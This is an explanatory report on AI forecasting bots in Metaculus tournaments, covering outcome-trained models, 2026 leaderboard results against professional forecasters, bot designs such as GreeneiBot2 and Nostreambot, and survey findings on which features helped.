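Bots can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the event itself. Several makers in the Fall tournament had seen their bots mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain answer. Old news or an invented fact can have the same effect. A cap limits the damage from all of these errors, including those caused by bugs the maker has not found yet.

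### Models trained on outcomes

Most bot makers used released language models without further training. Two startups, Lightning Rod and Mantic, also trained models specifically to forecast. The training uses questions whose answers are known. The model makes a forecast from information available before the event, a program scores the forecast against the outcome, and the training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to good forecasts.

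Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B is a fairly small model trained this way. In a backtest, meaning a test on questions whose answers were already known, it had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions held back from its training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, had 0.211. On live questions, Foresight-32B has reached first place in the sports section of ProphetArena, another forecasting benchmark.

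Lightning Rod's bot competed in Metaculus' Q2 tournament, qualified for the ten-bot team and came first on numeric questions. This is weaker evidence that the training helped, because the published results don't show which model the bot used. Of the 19 makers in the Q2 survey, one reported forecasting with a fine-tuned model, but Metaculus did not name that maker.

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. In a backtest on Metaculus' Q2 2025 questions, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 is perfect. On binary questions, that is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The trained model did about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

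Mantic's best combination in backtests included the trained model, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model helped partly because its errors differed from the other three models' errors. Mantic had not entered this combination in a live tournament when Metaculus reviewed the results in May 2026.

Backtests can overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may have learned the answer in its original training or the search may return an article written after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this, so the test has to exclude all later information. Mantic's live record is strong. It finished in the top ten of Metaculus' Summer 2025 Cup against human forecasters, while the template running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551. But Mantic's live entries may not have used the trained model.

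## 2026: scaffolded bots overtake the baseline and draw close to the professionals

Spring 2026 was the first season in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten. The best of them, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, came 18th of 173, and no other made the top 20. Metaculus published these results for the leaders on the 297 scored questions:

| Rank | Bot | Questions answered | Total score | Average per question | 95% interval of the average |
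|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 5,442 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 5,293 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 296 | 4,993 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| 4 | manticAI | 293 | 4,690 | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 4,162 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 289 | 4,093 | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 297 | 4,002 | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 |
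| 8 | CumulativeBot | 246 | 3,942 | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |
| 9 | mmBot | 290 | 3,816 | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 270 | 3,750 | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

Hobbyists built seven of these bots, including two of the top three. The other three came from startups, two from Preseen and one from Mantic. GreeneiBot2, manticAI and pgodzinai had also done well in Q4 2024, when all three finished in the top five.

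The order within the top ten means little, because the intervals are about 8.5 points wide and the averages differ by less than 6. Preseen-Chestnut averaged as much as Preseen-Atlas but came fifth because it answered 62 fewer questions.

### How much of the lead came from scaffolds

Metaculus concluded that language models had become much better at using scaffolds since Fall 2025. But newer models may explain part of the outside makers' lead over the Metac Bots, which kept the same models all season while outside makers could switch to newer ones. The ten highest-placed outside makers who answered the survey all used GPT-5.2 or later for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. None of the twelve best Metac Bots ran GPT-5.4.

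A newer model does not always forecast better, though. In a ranking of the Metac Bots alone, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points, GPT-5.2 8.6 and the much older o3 8.5, all with overlapping intervals. Reasoning effort had a more consistent effect. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher for all eight. If reasoning effort made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, although the results are not fully independent because all the models answered the same questions. For GPT-5.1, the extra reasoning added nearly 7 points per question, as much as some of the best scaffolds had added in the Fall.

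A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt, apparently from Wilson's earlier experiment, came 7th of the 65 Metac Bots, while no GPT-4.1 bot with the ordinary prompt made the top twelve. The same approach failed in Fall 2025, so its value is uncertain.

The search comparison was even less conclusive. Perplexity's best service averaged 3.5 points with DeepSeek-R1, and AskNews averaged 3.2. The interval for AskNews overlapped with the interval for a version that did no research. Research almost certainly helps on questions about current events, so the test was probably too noisy to detect even quite large differences.

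### Two near ties with the Pros

In Spring 2026 the team of ten bots scored −1.25 against the Pros over 99 questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in Q2 2025. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots scored −2.5 on binary questions, −5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on the 27 numeric ones. With so few multiple-choice and numeric questions, these differences could easily be luck.

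Nine of the ten individual Pros still outscored every bot, and only GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas beat the tenth. The teams may have been closer than the individuals because the Pros could already see one another's forecasts, so combining those forecasts added less new information.

In Summer 2026 the bots scored −0.26 against the Pros. Wilson gives this a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The margin of error implied by these figures is about 6 points either way, so either team could have been several points better. The improvement since Spring could also easily have been due to chance (p = 0.784). Among individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in Spring.

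Expanding the team beyond ten bots did not help. In Spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots. In Summer, teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A team of every bot includes many weak ones and dozens of Metac Bots, which are likely to make similar mistakes.

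### How GreeneiBot2 works

The Spring winner's code is private, but its maker has published an overview, which Metaculus summarises. The bot researches each question in several ways at once:

- AskNews provides recent news and a longer research report.
- Two Perplexity models search the web, one of them producing a more thorough report.
- GPT-5 runs its own web searches.
- "Link assistants" take screenshots of the pages that will settle the question and pass them to GPT-5 or to BrowserUse, a tool that lets a model operate a web browser.

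The screenshots address a common weakness of forecasting agents, which de Neufville says cannot always read web pages that people can, especially pages that use JavaScript. A program that downloads only the text may miss a chart or table that loads later.

After the research, GreeneiBot2 makes several forecasts, checks them against the site's rules and combines them. For numeric questions, it builds a distribution from percentiles and spikes.

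### Nostreambot and the shape of a numeric forecast

Language models usually give a numeric forecast as a few percentiles, which the bot's code has to turn into a full distribution. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that gasoline will average less than $3.90 a gallon, a 50% chance of less than $4.10 and a 90% chance of less than $4.40. The simplest method joins these points with straight lines, which spreads 40% of the probability evenly over the 20 cents below $4.10 and another 40% over the 30 cents above it. The resulting forecast treats $4.09 as 1.5 times as likely as $4.11, although there is no reason for such a sharp difference between them.

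Nostreambot, which came 11th in Spring and was again the best open-source entry, uses a method called PCHIP to draw a smooth curve through the points. An ordinary smooth curve can dip between two points, which would mean a negative probability, but PCHIP never lets the curve fall when the points are rising. *Metaculus Forecasting Bot*, by No-Stream, describes an earlier version of the code that also spread the tails of the distribution, which reduces the penalty when the answer is outside the range the model predicted.

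The bot gets its research from AskNews and Grok, and still includes Grok among the models whose median forecast it takes. Adding a model helps more when its errors differ from those of the others. If two models are each typically off by 10 percentage points, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error to 9.7 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 8.1 points when the correlation is 0.3. No-Stream built tools that measure these correlations on past runs and search for the best combination of models without paying for new forecasts.

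When the answer must be a whole number, a bot can raise its score considerably by putting all its probability on whole numbers. Airbus cannot deliver 61.5 aircraft in a month, but a smooth curve gives that value some probability. Metaculus divides the scale into narrow slices, and on a question with fewer possible answers, only a quarter of them might contain a whole number. A bot that moves all its probability into those slices quadruples the probability it gives to the right answer, whichever whole number that is. Metaculus calls these spiky forecasts "porcupine distributions". GreeneiBot2's spikes may have earned it some points this way, but spikes are also reasonable when one exact value is especially likely, such as an unchanged interest rate.

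### What the other leading entrants have disclosed

Preseen has revealed more about what its system can do than about how it works. According to de Neufville, who works with the company, its agent read official PDFs of Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. He thinks the main advantage of AI is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour and use historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast.

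Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats Preseen's claim that its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even if true, this is weak evidence of accuracy, because an AI can also make money by finding mispriced bets faster than people do. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the easy money was gone and other people's AIs were competing for the rest.

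Alexander (2026), who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are about six months behind the startups' specialised forecasters. One of those startups, FutureSearch, had invited him to try its system and write about it. FutureSearch's bot had a top-five average score in Spring but answered only 51 questions and came 41st.

Metaculus does not describe the designs of SynapseSeer, cassi and laertes. Laertes qualified for the Spring bot team despite finishing outside the overall top ten. In August it was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people. Bots took the top two places in that contest in September.

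A system called Cassi, presumably from the same maker, has also scored about as well as top human forecasters on ForecastBench, another benchmark. But some ForecastBench questions show entrants the current market price, and a forecaster can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it.

### Why the Fall survey's findings shrank

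The Spring survey tested 33 features on up to 42 bots. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two:

| Feature | Correlation with average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checking similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Downloading web pages | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| Hours spent on development | +0.32 | 0.039 |

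Metaculus adjusted these results with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which estimates what share of the apparent discoveries are false. The estimate was 24% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for the other three, well above Metaculus's 5% limit.

Three of the most promising features from Fall 2025 did much worse in Spring:

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 | −0.03 |
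| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |

The two surveys' figures cover different groups. The Fall correlations for capping and base rates cover only prize winners, while the correlation for sources covers all 39 makers. The Spring figures cover both winners and non-winners, but only those whose bots answered at least 100 questions. A feature could distinguish the best bots from other winners without distinguishing winners from non-winners.

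Chance is probably a larger part of the explanation. The Fall figures were among the strongest of many, and the strongest results in a small sample tend to shrink in a repeat test. By a rough calculation, the changes for base rates and sources are within the range expected from chance, and the change for capping is just outside it.

It is also hard to tell from the survey how well makers carried out an idea. One maker called base rates their "single biggest lever". Before reading any news, their bot looked up how often similar events had happened, and the code limited how far the model could move from that figure. Another maker might just add a line about base rates to the prompt and give the same survey answer. Metaculus also warns that the results may not apply to the whole field, because 62% of the makers in the analysis had won prizes, compared with 28% of all participants.

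### Extremizing and averaging in log-odds

Extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with the score (p = 0.055), the most negative of the 33 correlations. Several makers told Metaculus they had tried it and dropped it, though one reported that adjusting forecasts after the model's answer had worked.

The bot with the most striking decline came 20th in Fall with a fairly simple design that ran GPT-5 twice and Claude Sonnet 4 once. For Spring, its maker added extremizing, blended in the Metaculus community's forecasts, expanded the research and began averaging in log-odds. They also made the bot refuse to forecast when it had found too little information, which probably caused it to miss questions. It fell to about 63rd. The competition had also become stronger, and with so many changes at once, it is impossible to say which ones hurt the bot.

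Averaging in log-odds means taking the logit of each probability, averaging the logits and converting the result back. For forecasts of 2% and 30%:

- logit(2%) = ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89
- logit(30%) = ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85
- the average is −2.37, which converts to 8.6%

The ordinary average of 2% and 30% is 16%. The log-odds method gives 8.6% because it treats 2% as a much stronger claim than 30%. A forecast of 8.6% scores 8 points more than one of 16% if the event does not happen and 63 fewer if it does, so it is better when the true chance is below about 12%.

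This makes sense if the model that gave 2% had information the other lacked, but it also gives more influence to a bad forecast near zero. If the first model had misread the question and answered 0.1%, the log-odds average would be 2%, while the ordinary average would be 15%.

Extremizing afterwards pushes the forecast further in the same direction. With the multiplier of 1.5 from the Platt scaling example, 8.6% becomes 2.8%. Although the two models disagreed widely, the final forecast is almost as confident as the more extreme model's. If the event happens, the final forecast scores 175 points less than the ordinary average would have.

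### Self-critique and extra roles

Asking a model to criticise its own forecast had almost no correlation with the score (−0.07, p = 0.675), and makers disagreed about whether it helped. One called debate "powerful". Another had the bot reread its past output and use tools to correct it, and thought this explained a late rise up the leaderboard. But a model that lacks an important fact often still lacks it when checking its work. One maker found that every supposedly independent forecaster in their bot had made the same silly assumption about a question's rules.

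Another bot began with 13 roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several specialist analysts. Its maker found that the extra roles added cost and delay without a matching gain in accuracy, and cut the design to two models, weighted 70% and 30%. The maker also gave the forecasters raw search results instead of a model's summary of the research. The bot improved on its Fall performance, but the maker thought that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 had made more difference than any change to the prompts.

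### Misread rules, leaked answers and empty budgets

Some of the largest losses came from bots misunderstanding questions. A Metaculus question about whether something will happen before a certain date usually counts only events after the question opens. If the event has happened once before, a bot may find the news report and answer 99%, even though the question is whether it will happen again. One maker lost 90 points because the bot did not know this convention. Another said a similar mistake had caused their worst result, almost twice as bad as their next worst.

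Makers also disagreed about backtesting. The maker whose bot fell to 63rd wished they had tested each change on past questions. Another distrusted such tests because a bot's search can turn up the answer. Comparing two versions on the same questions does not fully solve this, because the version that searches more thoroughly is also more likely to find the answer. The second maker recommended writing questions that will resolve within days and waiting for the results.

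The same maker had once added an expensive reasoning model that used up the day's budget in about four questions. The bot then forecast 50% on every question without reporting an error. If the other bots give an event a 10% chance and it does not happen, a forecast of 50% scores about 59 points less than theirs. A skipped question scores zero, so the bot would usually have scored higher by submitting nothing.
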